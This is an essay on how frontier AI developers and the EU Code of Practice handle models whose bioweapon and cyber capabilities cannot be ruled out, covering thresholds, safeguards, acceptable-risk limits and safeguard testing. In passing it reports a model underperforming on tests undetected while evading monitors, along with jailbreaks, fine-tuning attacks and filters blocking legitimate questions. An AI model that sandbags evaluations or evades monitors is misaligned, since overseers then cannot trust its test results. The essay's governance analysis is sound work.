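# Regulatory obligations for AI models whose dangerous capabilities cannot be excluded

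## When a developer can no longer show that a model is incapable

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release for abilities that could help someone kill many people, chiefly by making a biological or chemical weapon or by attacking computer systems. Developers used to justify a release by citing poor results on these tests, but in 2025 that justification began to fail. The leading models of late 2026 outscore specialists on hard biology tests, and developers release them anyway, arguing that safeguards will keep the dangerous abilities from people who would misuse them. A *safeguard* is a measure that stops people from misusing a capable model, or stops the model itself from doing harm. Examples are training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, vetting users and monitoring what they do.

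Governments have written rules for these models. The European Union has a code of practice, California and New York have statutes, Britain and the United States run institutes that test models, and the US federal government added further measures in 2026. The rules differ most over whether a developer that cannot rule out dangerous capabilities must provide evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, or only describe what it is doing about the risk.

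### Capability thresholds and the inability argument

A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer or a rule requires stronger safeguards. Developers have written their own thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three categories of ability, including biological and chemical ability and cybersecurity. A model counts as "High" in the biological and chemical category if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. A model counts as "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

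Anthropic's equivalent, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic restated them in September 2026 in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety report published with the model. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2, which concerns new weapons, if it can replace the handful of world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

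All of these thresholds describe help that somebody would get in the real world, so a developer has to infer from test scores whether a model meets them. The *inability argument* is the easiest way to do that. If the model fails at the tasks an attacker would need help with, even when testers try hard to get its best work, then it cannot give that help and the developer may release it. The argument is attractive because it holds whatever users do. A model that lacks the ability stays harmless even if someone gets past its refusals, or steals its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and runs it without safeguards.

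A low score on a dangerous-capability test can be strong evidence that a model is safe, but a high score is much weaker evidence that it is dangerous. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 95% of dangerous models would beat human experts on a virology test, and that 50% of harmless models would too, because answering questions about viruses is easier than growing one. Suppose also that a new model has a 50% chance of being dangerous before it is tested. If it scores below the experts, that chance falls to about 9%. If it beats them, the chance rises only to about 66%. If 95% of harmless models could also beat the experts, the test would no longer distinguish the two groups, and the chance would stay at 50% whatever the score. A developer whose model gets a top score can therefore no longer use the test as evidence of safety, but the score doesn't prove that the model is dangerous.

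Two recent models have outscored experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions, some with images, about laboratory work with viruses. Experts average 22.1%. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, and the biosecurity group SecureBio (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, put OpenAI's newest flagship at about 61%. Mythos 5.1 also scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two longer tasks in which a model plans how to acquire a pathogen, above Anthropic's threshold of 0.80. Anthropic still concluded only that Mythos 5.1 "may" cross CB-1. It had particular doubts about a third test, in which models design DNA fragments to evade DNA suppliers' screening, because a design that passes the automatic grader might not work in a cell. Scores of this kind also don't measure what an ordinary user can get from a model. SecureBio excludes refused questions from its figures, so they reflect what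 the model knows when it answers.

Low scores have also become harder to trust. A model may refuse a test question that it could have answered, so Anthropic ran several of its tests on a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safeguards, but even that version sometimes refused or underperformed. A model might also fail deliberately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in trials where the company pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on tests without being detected. Because Astra was acting under instruction, this is not evidence that it hides its abilities unprompted. But a developer who argues that a model is incapable now has to explain why its poor results are genuine.

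### From "incapable" to "cannot rule out"

Anthropic reached this point in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. The company grades its protections in AI Safety Levels and had released all its earlier models under the second level, ASL-2. It released Opus 4 under ASL-3, which calls for defenses against sophisticated non-state attackers, although it had not established that the model needed them. Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor on the important tests, so Anthropic "could not rule out the need" for the higher level, according to its report on the decision. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky". Anthropic later said its specific worry was that the model might help people with basic scientific training who set out to build chemical, biological, radiological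 or nuclear weapons.

The new protections are an example of what can replace an argument that a model is incapable. Anthropic added classifiers, separate systems that read requests and answers as they pass and block a narrow class of weapons-related content. It paid outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably defeat the safeguards across many questions, and it monitored use for signs of them. It protected the weights with more than 100 security controls, including a cap on outgoing network traffic to prevent a thief from copying so large a file quickly. The company expected people to find new jailbreaks and planned to repair the system as they did. It also kept the right to relax the protections if later tests showed that Opus 4 fell below the threshold.

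OpenAI followed in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out tasks for users. It treated the product as High in biology and chemistry and switched on the corresponding safeguards, while stating that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model met the definition of High. It used nearly the same wording for GPT-5. The precaution became standard practice, and by GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI was also applying High safeguards in biology and cybersecurity to its Instant models.

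On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cybersecurity ability in Astra, a model still in development. Without waiting for more tests, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and set up monitoring of every use in which the model acted as an agent. On September 3, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra and stated that the model "meets our Critical threshold". Because OpenAI could no longer claim that the model lacked this ability, the public release relied on safeguards and on the model's own good behavior. The November 17 successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, carry the same Critical rating for cybersecurity and a High rating for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement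 Tier* (2026).

The doubt about biology has lasted much longer. Sixteen months after Opus 4, Anthropic still found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes CB-1, and treated the much stronger Mythos 5.1 as if it did. This is probably partly because testers can let a model attack a real computer system in a sealed environment, but nobody will let one guide a novice all the way to a working pathogen. Another reason is that Anthropic allows itself to spend less time on whether a model has crossed a threshold when the safeguards for that threshold are already in place. This is a sensible use of staff, but it means the uncertainty can become permanent.

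Developers still make inability arguments, but about a higher level of capability, which is CB-2 at Anthropic and Critical biology at OpenAI. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate set of tests for Critical biology. Inability arguments are becoming harder to support at this higher level too. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it judged the model to be below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

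The evidence on Mythos 5.1 included an exercise in which five biologists, each working with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defense against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plant-disease specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. However, no expert who tested whether Mythos 5.1 could help with weapons rated it equal to a world-leading specialist, and reviewers found wrong doses, overconfident plans and few new ideas. Anthropic concluded that the model falls short of CB-2 but still restricted access to its more sensitive biology skills.

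The verdict was the same for Mythos 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with it but complained that nobody outside could tell what result would have changed it. The complaint is fair. Unless a developer commits beforehand to a result that would count as crossing the threshold, outsiders cannot tell whether a model is safely below the threshold or the developer keeps raising it as models improve. Anthropic sells the model to vetted organizations as Mythos 5.2 and to everybody else as Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), these safeguards allow the company "to make it available to all users".

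### Who bears the doubt

People can easily confuse a model that tests have failed to show is harmless with one that tests have shown is dangerous. When OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent its precautionary rating, OpenAI wrote that it lacked definitive evidence that the model could provide meaningful help to novices, but Fortune (2025) reported that the rating meant the model could.

Legislators need to distinguish between a model shown to have a dangerous ability and one not shown to lack it, because the distinction decides who has to act. A rule could require a developer to install strong safeguards if its model has the ability, or it could require them unless the developer has shown that the model lacks it. Both versions lead to the same result for a model that is plainly weak or plainly dangerous, but they lead to opposite results for Claude Opus 4 on identical evidence. Under the first, the developer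 doesn't have to do anything until somebody proves the danger, while under the second it must install the safeguards at once. Anthropic's self-imposed policy in 2025 was of the second kind, since it required the company to apply the higher standard to any model not yet shown to be "sufficiently far below" a threshold. A statute that doesn't address the point still makes a choice, because the model is then released and the public bears the risk.

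There are good reasons to resolve doubt against the developer. It holds the model and the test data, it earns money from the release, and conclusive proof of danger might come only from an attack. The usual reply is that nobody can prove a negative and that caution has drawbacks. Anthropic acknowledges, for example, that its classifiers sometimes block legitimate questions. These drawbacks seem to me a matter of degree, and they bear on how strict the limit should be. The objection about proving a negative is weaker than it appears, because a rule can require evidence that the risk falls below a stated level without requiring certainty.

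Such evidence is an *acceptable-risk demonstration*, a reasoned case that a model's remaining risk, with its safeguards on, is below a stated limit. The alternative is a *disclosure regime*, which requires a developer to publish or report what it does about risk but sets no limit on the risk itself. A developer that honestly describes weak safeguards can satisfy a disclosure regime but would be unable to make an acceptable-risk demonstration.

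Engineers' standard way to show that a system is safe enough for a given use is a *safety case*, a structured argument that splits a main claim into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. A safety case based on a model's inability is short, with one main premise. A case built on safeguards needs many more. The filters have to withstand the effort a real attacker would make, the vetting has to catch impostors, the monitoring has to detect trouble in time, and nobody must steal the weights. Each of these is all or part of a *safeguard claim*, a developer's statement that its safeguards reduce a stated risk to an acceptable level. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) already takes much of this form in its section on models that might act against their developer's wishes. It makes its argument in eight numbered claims, several with sub-claims, and lists ways the argument could be wrong. Some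 reformers want to make safety cases compulsory.

### Four questions and an example

Four questions bring out the differences between the regimes.

- Who sets the limit on acceptable risk?
- What evidence does the developer owe?
- Who checks that evidence?
- Who can stop a release?

Under a company's own policy, the company is the answer to the first and last questions. The August 2026 Risk Report lists changes that Anthropic had made to its own thresholds for new biological and chemical weapons and for the automation of AI research. The company also decides what evidence is enough, and outside testers such as SecureBio see a model before release because the developer gives them access. A law can change any of the four answers, or none of them.

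In a hypothetical case, a model scores above human experts on every biology test. Its developer cannot argue that the model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities, so it relies on filters, user vetting and monitoring. Before release, outside testers spent 40 hours looking for a way past these safeguards and found one general bypass, which worked on every kind of dangerous biology question. The developer has since patched it.

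Reasonable people could disagree about what that record shows. Some would find it reassuring, because 40 hours of skilled work is more than most would-be attackers can manage and the testers found the flaw before any attacker did. Others would answer that 40 hours is one working week, that a determined group could spend many weeks, and that patching this bypass doesn't show how long the next one would take to find.

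## How the EU Code of Practice decides whether a capable model may be released

If the developer in that example followed the EU's code of practice, it would have to resolve the disagreement by deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It would mostly set its own definition of "acceptable", but it would have to explain its reasons in writing to a regulator and hold the model back if the risk was too high.

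### The legal duty behind the Code

The duty comes from the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 55 (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*) applies to developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". They must evaluate their models, including by attacking them as a hostile user would, "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act defines a *systemic risk* as one that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely through the products built on them. Article 55 does not use the word "acceptable" or specify how far a developer must reduce the risk.

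The Act identifies these models mainly by the computation used to train them. Under *Article 51*, which the European Commission has published online with the amendments of July 2026, a model is presumed to belong to the most capable group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it can change the threshold.

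A developer may contest the presumption. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the threshold, and it can argue at that point that the model falls short of the most advanced models. This is a kind of inability argument in which the developer bears the burden of proof and a public authority, the Commission, accepts or rejects the argument. It is of little use to a company at the frontier, because the company's own model is among the most advanced.

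Article 55 is too general to guide a developer's day-to-day decisions, so the EU commissioned a code of practice, which the Commission published on July 10, 2025. Independent experts drafted it in consultation with companies and civil society. The relevant part is its Safety and Security chapter, which is reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The experts who led the drafting wrote in an accompanying statement that they had designed the chapter for only about 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years.

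Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the signatories, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code as an adequate way for them to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. A developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. The Code probably influences the Commission's judgment of those means too, since *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published by the research group GovAI in October 2026, notes that the Code informs how the Commission assesses non-signatories.

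Complying with the Code does not create a presumption of conformity with the Act, although *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) and *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) both state that it does. Article 55 attaches that presumption only to harmonized standards, which are European technical standards adopted at the Commission's request. The Code's drafters, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, wrote in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence" of compliance. The Commission could therefore conclude that a signatory had followed every step and still mitigated too little.

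### Identifying and estimating the risks

A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document that sets out how it assesses risks and which risks it will accept. It must finalize the Framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It then fully assesses the model at least once before release, identifying the systemic risks, analyzing each one and deciding whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

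Four risks are on every signatory's list, whatever its model can do:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm.** The model makes attacks or accidents possible, for example by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious people or by increasing the damage they could do.
- **Loss of control.** People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offense.** The model makes large, sophisticated cyberattacks possible, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
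- **Harmful manipulation.** The model strategically distorts the beliefs or behavior of large populations or of people who take high-stakes decisions.

A developer therefore can't skip biology just because its model seems weak at it. It must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* describes the result as a compromise between people who wanted to focus on extreme risks and people who wanted equal attention paid to issues such as fundamental rights. The first group got more of what it wanted, since fundamental rights barely feature in the four specified risks.

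For each risk, the developer writes scenarios of how the harm might occur. It then collects background information, tests the model and works out the pathways from the model to the harm. In testing, it must draw out at least as much of the model's ability as the misusers in its scenarios could, and minimize the chance that the model deceives its testers by underperforming. These requirements address the doubts about low scores that have made inability arguments harder to trust.

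Measure 3.4 (the chapter's ten commitments are divided into numbered measures) then requires the developer to estimate the probability and severity of the harm. The developer may express this as a range of percentages multiplied by a range of damage in euros, as separate ratings such as "unlikely" for probability and "high" for impact, or as a single rating such as "moderate". For biological attacks, adjectives might be more honest, because there is no long record of AI-assisted attacks from which to calculate a rate. But an outsider can't easily check an adjective against a limit, or compare one company's "moderate" with another's.

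### Tiers, the safety margin and the decision

The most important step is Measure 4.1, under which the developer decides whether the estimated risk is acceptable. For each of the four specified risks, the developer must define *systemic risk tiers*, which are levels of risk described mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and they must include at least one that the model has not reached. For other risks, the developer may use different criteria if tiers don't suit those risks. Developers' existing scales, such as Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2, are much like these tiers in form.

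A model's tier does not by itself determine whether the model may be released. Filters and user vetting do not change the underlying model's capabilities, so if the tier alone decided, such safeguards could never make a dangerous model acceptable. The Framework must describe, at a high level, the safeguards that the developer would need at each tier. The developer must also explain how it uses the tiers to judge each risk and the overall risk, and why this approach ensures that the risks are acceptable.

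The tier has to be measurable, and it measures capability, but the release of a capable model depends on how much risk remains once safeguards are in place. The Code permits a developer to build risk estimates into its tiers but does not require it. A signatory could therefore have a precise, well-tested definition of "can significantly help a novice" and only a loose description of how good its filters must be once a model meets that definition. GovAI seems to have had a related problem in mind when it recommended that developers map each capability threshold to a named response.

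The developer must also apply a *safety margin*, an allowance for being wrong. The margin must cover changes in the source of the risk, such as a model gaining abilities after its assessment; errors in the assessment, including tests that failed to bring out everything the model can do; and the failure of safeguards, which users might get around or switch off.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a developer will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of somebody using its model in a mass-casualty attack. It estimates the chance at 1 in 50,000, one fifth of that limit. The Code lists the historical accuracy of similar assessments among the uncertainties that the safety margin should reflect. If the developer's past estimates turned out to be ten times too low, the real chance could be 1 in 5,000, twice the limit, and the developer would have to add safeguards or hold the model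 back. A developer that had written only "unlikely" could not do this calculation. It could still apply a margin, for example by treating a model that comes close to a tier as if it had reached that tier, but nobody could say whether the margin was large enough.

Each risk must be acceptable, and so must all of them together. If the same developer set a limit of 1 in 10,000 for each of the four specified risks, and the model came just under all four limits, the chance that at least one of the harms would occur in a year could be nearly 1 in 2,500. The developer would also need to explain why that combined risk was acceptable. The Code has no method for adding the risks up, and it is hard to see how anyone could add up risks described with adjectives instead of numbers.

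Under Measure 4.2, the developer may proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, or if it can foresee that they soon won't be, it must keep the model off the market, restrict who can use it, or withdraw a model already released, depending on what the situation requires. It must then add safeguards and assess the model again before going ahead. The rule covers release, development and use, including the company's own use. OpenAI's pause of some internal work on Astra is the kind of step that Measure 4.2 can require. The full assessment is compulsory before a model goes on the market and, in some circumstances, again after release. During development, lighter tests at points the developer has chosen may be enough.

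### Writing the justification down

The developer explains its decision in a *Model Report* to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Under Measure 7.2, the report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. It must also describe how the developer decided to proceed, whether outsiders influenced the decision, and the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

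Under this last requirement, a developer that argues "our filters make this model safe" also has to say what would show that they don't, such as a particular kind of successful attack on the filters, or a new software tool that would make the model much better at planning laboratory work. A signatory of the Code therefore has to tell the AI Office what would change its verdict, which is what Zvi Mowshowitz wanted to know about Mythos 5.2. The public might see only a summary of this answer, and sometimes nothing.

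After release, Measure 7.6 requires a developer to update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification. One ground is that a condition it named has come true. Others include serious incidents, near misses, a material change in the model's abilities or uses, and better testing methods that cast doubt on the original results. If the developer plans to change the model in a way that triggers an update, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. In other cases it must finish within "a reasonable amount of time". If the model is among the developer's most capable on the market, the developer must also give the AI Office an updated report every six months, with exceptions, such as when the model has not changed.

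The developer decides whether to release the model without waiting for the AI Office's approval, though it normally has to provide the report by the time of release. The Code encourages some separation of powers within the company. One way to satisfy Measure 8.1 is to assign monitoring of the risk process to a senior executive who isn't also in charge of research or products.

### When tests cannot exclude the capability

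Under Measure 4.2, the developer of a model like Claude Opus 4 must positively establish that the risk is acceptable. Uncertainty about the risk therefore counts against the developer, much as it did under Anthropic's own policy in 2025. The Code's introduction also cites the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess.

A developer that cannot exclude a dangerous capability can either gather better evidence that the model lacks it, or assume that the model has it and show that the safeguards are sufficient. Weak tests favor the second option, because the safety margin has to allow for the possibility that they underestimated the model. Anthropic and OpenAI have been doing roughly this with their "cannot rule out" releases. The Code turns that practice into a commitment and requires a written argument that the safeguards are sufficient.

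At least one tier has to be above the model, so a developer whose model reaches the top of its scale must define a higher tier. GPT-6 Astra meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, so OpenAI would have needed to do this if the scale it uses under the Code has no tier above Critical.

A company whose model has passed every danger tier it defined can add a higher one that the model hasn't reached, but doing so does not make the model acceptable. The company must still justify the risk at the tier the model has reached, with its safeguards on. The higher tier seems meant to keep the company looking ahead, since there is always a named ability that it should test for and prepare safeguards against. The Framework must also estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far, and give the assumptions behind the estimate.

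A developer could still abuse the requirement by setting the next tier so far beyond current models that none would reach it for years. It could then forecast that the tier is a long way off and prepare little for it. The Code requires tiers to be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating the risk, and a tier too distant to be useful would presumably fail that test. But someone would have to argue that it fails, starting from the developer's own explanation of why it put the tier there.

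### Whether "acceptable" means anything outside the company

The Code's main weakness is that the developer writes the tiers, sets the limit and decides whether the model is within it. The glossary in the Future of Life Institute's edition of the chapter has no entry for "acceptable", and it defines "systemic risk acceptance criteria" as whatever criteria the developer's Framework uses to decide whether risks are acceptable. Read alone, this definition is circular, because a risk is acceptable if it meets the criteria.

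Measure 4.1 is less circular because it requires a developer to justify how its use of the tiers *ensures* that the risks are acceptable. If "acceptable" meant only "within the developer's tiers", any set of tiers would ensure this automatically, and the developer would have nothing to justify. The requirement makes sense only if some risks would be unacceptable even when the developer's criteria permitted them. It therefore depends on an outside standard, which the Code does not state.

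Other AI rules and frameworks offer no obvious method that the Code's readers could borrow for setting limits on acceptable risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that established risk-management standards usually base such limits on explicit methods for finding a tolerable level of risk, while AI developers mostly rely on capability thresholds that trigger safeguards. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major AI framework has defined acceptable risk in measurable terms. The AI Act requires the remaining risk of "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring or law enforcement, to be acceptable. But according to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026), the EU has not presented a method for calculating risk there either.

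The closest thing to an outside standard is the practice of other developers. Frameworks must be "state of the art", meaning at the forefront of research, governance and technology and beyond the best practice accepted among developers of such models. A company whose limit was much laxer than its competitors' would struggle to meet that description, but if all the companies relaxed their limits together, none would stand out. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes one way this could happen. Many developers now judge a model by its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to a baseline such as the risk from models already available. Each release raises the baseline for the next, so each can appear to add little risk while the total keeps growing. Measure 4.1 does not forbid developers from arguing this way.

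The Code doesn't require developers to consult anyone else about how much risk is acceptable. The Framework must describe whether outside input, including from governments, affects decisions to proceed, so a company can comply by writing that it doesn't. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded companies' documents against a detailed list of criteria, gave one developer 0% for how it set its risk tolerance. It found no evidence that the developer had consulted the public or sought a regulator's view on what risk is acceptable. This is only one company, and the grade is based on what it published, so it may have done more.

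Critics also doubt that the regulator can learn much from what developers submit. GovAI found that developers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate and report biological risks, and that their different methods, baselines and formats make the results hard to compare. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argued that the AI Office has little power over the definitions against which it enforces the rules. Developers decide what "safe" means and when they have tested enough, and in Martino Lena's view nobody requires them to disclose that these are decisions.

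That last point goes too far for signatories, who have to justify their acceptance criteria and describe how they decided to release each model. These are the kind of decisions Martino Lena wants to expose. Comparison is still a problem, because two companies could each explain their choices fully and honestly and the AI Office might still be unable to tell which had accepted more risk.

Requiring a company to justify its decision, and not just describe it, makes it harder to accept a catastrophic risk with weak safeguards, because the company must argue in detail that the risk is acceptable even allowing for the safeguards to fail. Others can also challenge the argument. A regulator who couldn't calculate the right limit might still notice that the evidence doesn't support the company's conclusion, or that the margin doesn't account for a failure that has already happened. If the company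 later loosens a tier, it must record how and why in a changelog. The duty to justify works best against inconsistent or incomplete arguments. It does much less against a company that openly accepts more risk than the public would and argues for it coherently.

For now, developers have to propose their own limit on acceptable risk, though an outside definition may still develop. The Commission can publish guidance, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) closely interprets the part of the Code about who inside a company is responsible for risk, but not how much risk is acceptable. In the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026), the commentary's general editor, Christoph Winter, warned that many of the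 Act's most important provisions on these models "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation". Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, went further and argued that the Act builds uncertainty about systemic risk into the law instead of resolving it.

### The example model under the Code

Biological harm is automatically on the list for the hypothetical model, whose safeguards took outside testers 40 hours to bypass. Suppose the developer has two tiers. The lower tier covers models that can significantly help people with basic scientific training, and the higher tier covers models that can replace leading specialists. The developer can't show that its model is below the lower tier, so it treats that tier as reached.

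For the higher tier, written tests alone won't show that the model falls short of a leading specialist, because it beats experts on all of them. The developer could have specialists judge the model's help on long, realistic tasks, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. If those exercises were also inconclusive, the cautious reading of the Code is that the developer could no longer count the higher tier as unreached and would need to define a third tier.

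The company then has to decide whether the risk is acceptable, which depends heavily on the limit it has chosen. Two companies with identical models and test records could reach different decisions. Suppose Company A's Framework treats the risk at the lower tier as acceptable if there is no known general bypass at the time of release, while Company B's requires that a skilled outside team would need at least 200 hours to find one. If testers found a bypass in 40 hours and it has since been patched, Company A can release its model, but Company B has to strengthen its filters and test them again. Both limits are measurable, and the Code does not prescribe either.

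Company A has the harder report to write. Its safety margin must account for users bypassing the safeguards, which its own testers have just done in a working week. It would need a reason to believe that the next bypass will take much longer to find, or that vetting and monitoring would stop an attacker who found one. It might have good evidence of this. But if it can show only that it has fixed the known bypass, it has not explained why the risk is acceptable, and the AI Office would have grounds to object.

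The conditions under which a company says its justification would no longer hold matter almost as much as the limit. Suppose Company A lists "a new general bypass that works for more than 48 hours" as one such condition. A month after release, a user publishes a bypass that takes the company four days to fix. Company A must then reassess the model and update its report, and it must restrict access if it finds that the risk is no longer acceptable. If it had written only that its safeguards might "become less effective", it could have argued much more easily that four days didn't count.

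## What the EU Code requires as evidence that safeguards work

To justify a release, Company A would need evidence that its filters, vetting and monitoring can withstand determined attackers. The Code regulates how developers test their safeguards and what they must show the AI Office, but it sets no pass mark for the evidence.

### The more a release depends on a safeguard, the more testing it needs

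Measure 5.1, in the chapter that Samwald and colleagues drafted, requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". It gives jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks as examples. In a fine-tuning attack, someone retrains a model on new examples so that it stops refusing. The developer must also take into account how it releases the model. Filters on a company's servers protect a model that people use through a website, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without those filters. A company that publishes its weights would need protection inside the model itself, for example by removing dangerous material from the training data, and evidence that attackers could not easily train the ability back in.

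Safeguards are "sufficiently" robust if they make the risk acceptable under the developer's own limit. Appendix 3.3 requires the developer to test a safeguard more broadly and deeply the more the decision to release the model depends on it.

This rule is most demanding for models that nobody can show to lack dangerous capabilities. Suppose that two developers each accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a mass-casualty attack. The first has a weak model whose risk without safeguards would be 1 in 20,000. The risk would stay under the limit even if its filters failed completely, so the developer needs little evidence about them. The second can't rule out dangerous capabilities and estimates the risk without safeguards at 1 in 200. Its safeguards must stop at least 98% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, even before it adds a safety margin.

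To be 95% confident that its filters block more than 98% of attacks, a developer would need to see about 150 test attacks fail in a row, assuming the tests were a random sample of what real attackers would try. Real attackers also share their methods, and a single universal jailbreak could defeat the filters for everyone who has it. The developer therefore also needs to know how long it takes to find such a jailbreak and how soon its staff would notice one in use.

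Appendix 3.3 partly covers this. The developer must consider whether its safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has already bypassed them, and how likely they are to become more or less effective. In the example from earlier sections, the bypass that testers found in 40 hours still counts as evidence after the developer patches it.

The rule applies to specific safeguards, so testing one heavily doesn't make up for neglecting another. If a developer relies on monitoring to catch people who get past the filters, it has to test the monitoring. It could ask testers to pose as customers and measure how long they can misuse the model before staff close their accounts.

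### Testing what the safeguards hold back

A developer can't say how much its safeguards reduce the risk until it knows what the model could do without them. Appendix 3.2 therefore covers *elicitation*, which means drawing out a model's full abilities. To match the attackers in the developer's scenarios, testers might give the model more computing time, better tools or extra training.

Allowing a model several attempts at a task can greatly raise its score. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares Appendix 3.2 with companies' disclosures, notes that Anthropic reported some weapons-related results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "pass@5", which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds on 20% of single attempts would score about 67%. The higher figure is realistic for an attacker who can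 recognize the right answer, such as a hacker who can run the code, but less realistic for a novice who can't tell a working laboratory protocol from a faulty one.

Testers must also use the model as customers will, with the same tools and surrounding software. If other companies already build similar models into a kind of product, and the developer can't rule out that use for its own model, the tests must cover it. The European Commission cites this requirement as one way the Code already applies to AI agents.

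Fine-tuning can help testers catch a model that deliberately underperforms. If a small amount of extra training makes its scores jump, the model probably had the ability already. But OpenAI's trials with Astra showed that testers can't count on catching this, so the safety margin has to allow for undetected underperformance.

Under Appendix 3.4, testers need expertise in the risk and, where appropriate, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and to its internal workings. They also need engineers who can find the software bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and methods, including time to design the tests and analyze the results.

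The 20 days are a guide, so a shorter period isn't automatically a breach. If the outside testers in the example had only one working week in total, the developer would have to explain why a quarter of the usual time was enough. If they spent 40 hours on attacks within a month-long project, they would be within the guide. The Code has no rule about when testers may stop looking for bypasses. Martino Lena wants developers to disclose this choice, among others. It matters a lot here because a company that stops after a week without finding a bypass might have found one the next week.

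### What the AI Office receives

Measure 7.3 requires a developer to include in its Model Report all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risk. The developer must explain how it ran and scored each test, how it drew out the model's abilities and, where possible, how the model's scores compare with people's scores. It must also describe the limitations of its safeguards.

The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that the AI Office can form its own view of the results. Five samples will reveal common faults but can easily miss rarer ones. If refusals spoiled half of the answers in a test, five samples would have a 97% chance of including at least one refusal. If refusals spoiled only a tenth, the chance would be 41%, and the AI Office would need 29 samples to raise it to 95%. The Code lets the AI Office ask for more samples,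 but it might not know that it needs them.

The most useful requirement for judging a safeguard claim is a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and the risk with the model "fully elicited". Suppose two models each pose a risk of 1 in 50,000 with safeguards, but without them one would pose a risk of 1 in 40,000 and the other a risk of 1 in 200. If their developers report only the risk with safeguards, the models look identical. But if the safeguards failed completely, the risk from the first would barely change, while the risk from the second would be 250 times higher.

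*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, published by the research group FAR.AI, argues that companies should report test results from both before and after they apply safeguards. Its case study of four older models, including GPT-4o, shows why outsiders can't easily make this comparison. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated the models' knowledge of dangerous chemistry from questions harmless enough not to trigger the filters. A developer does have that access, but it can still describe both risks only in words, and a fall from "high" to "moderate" reveals little about how much the safeguards reduce the risk.

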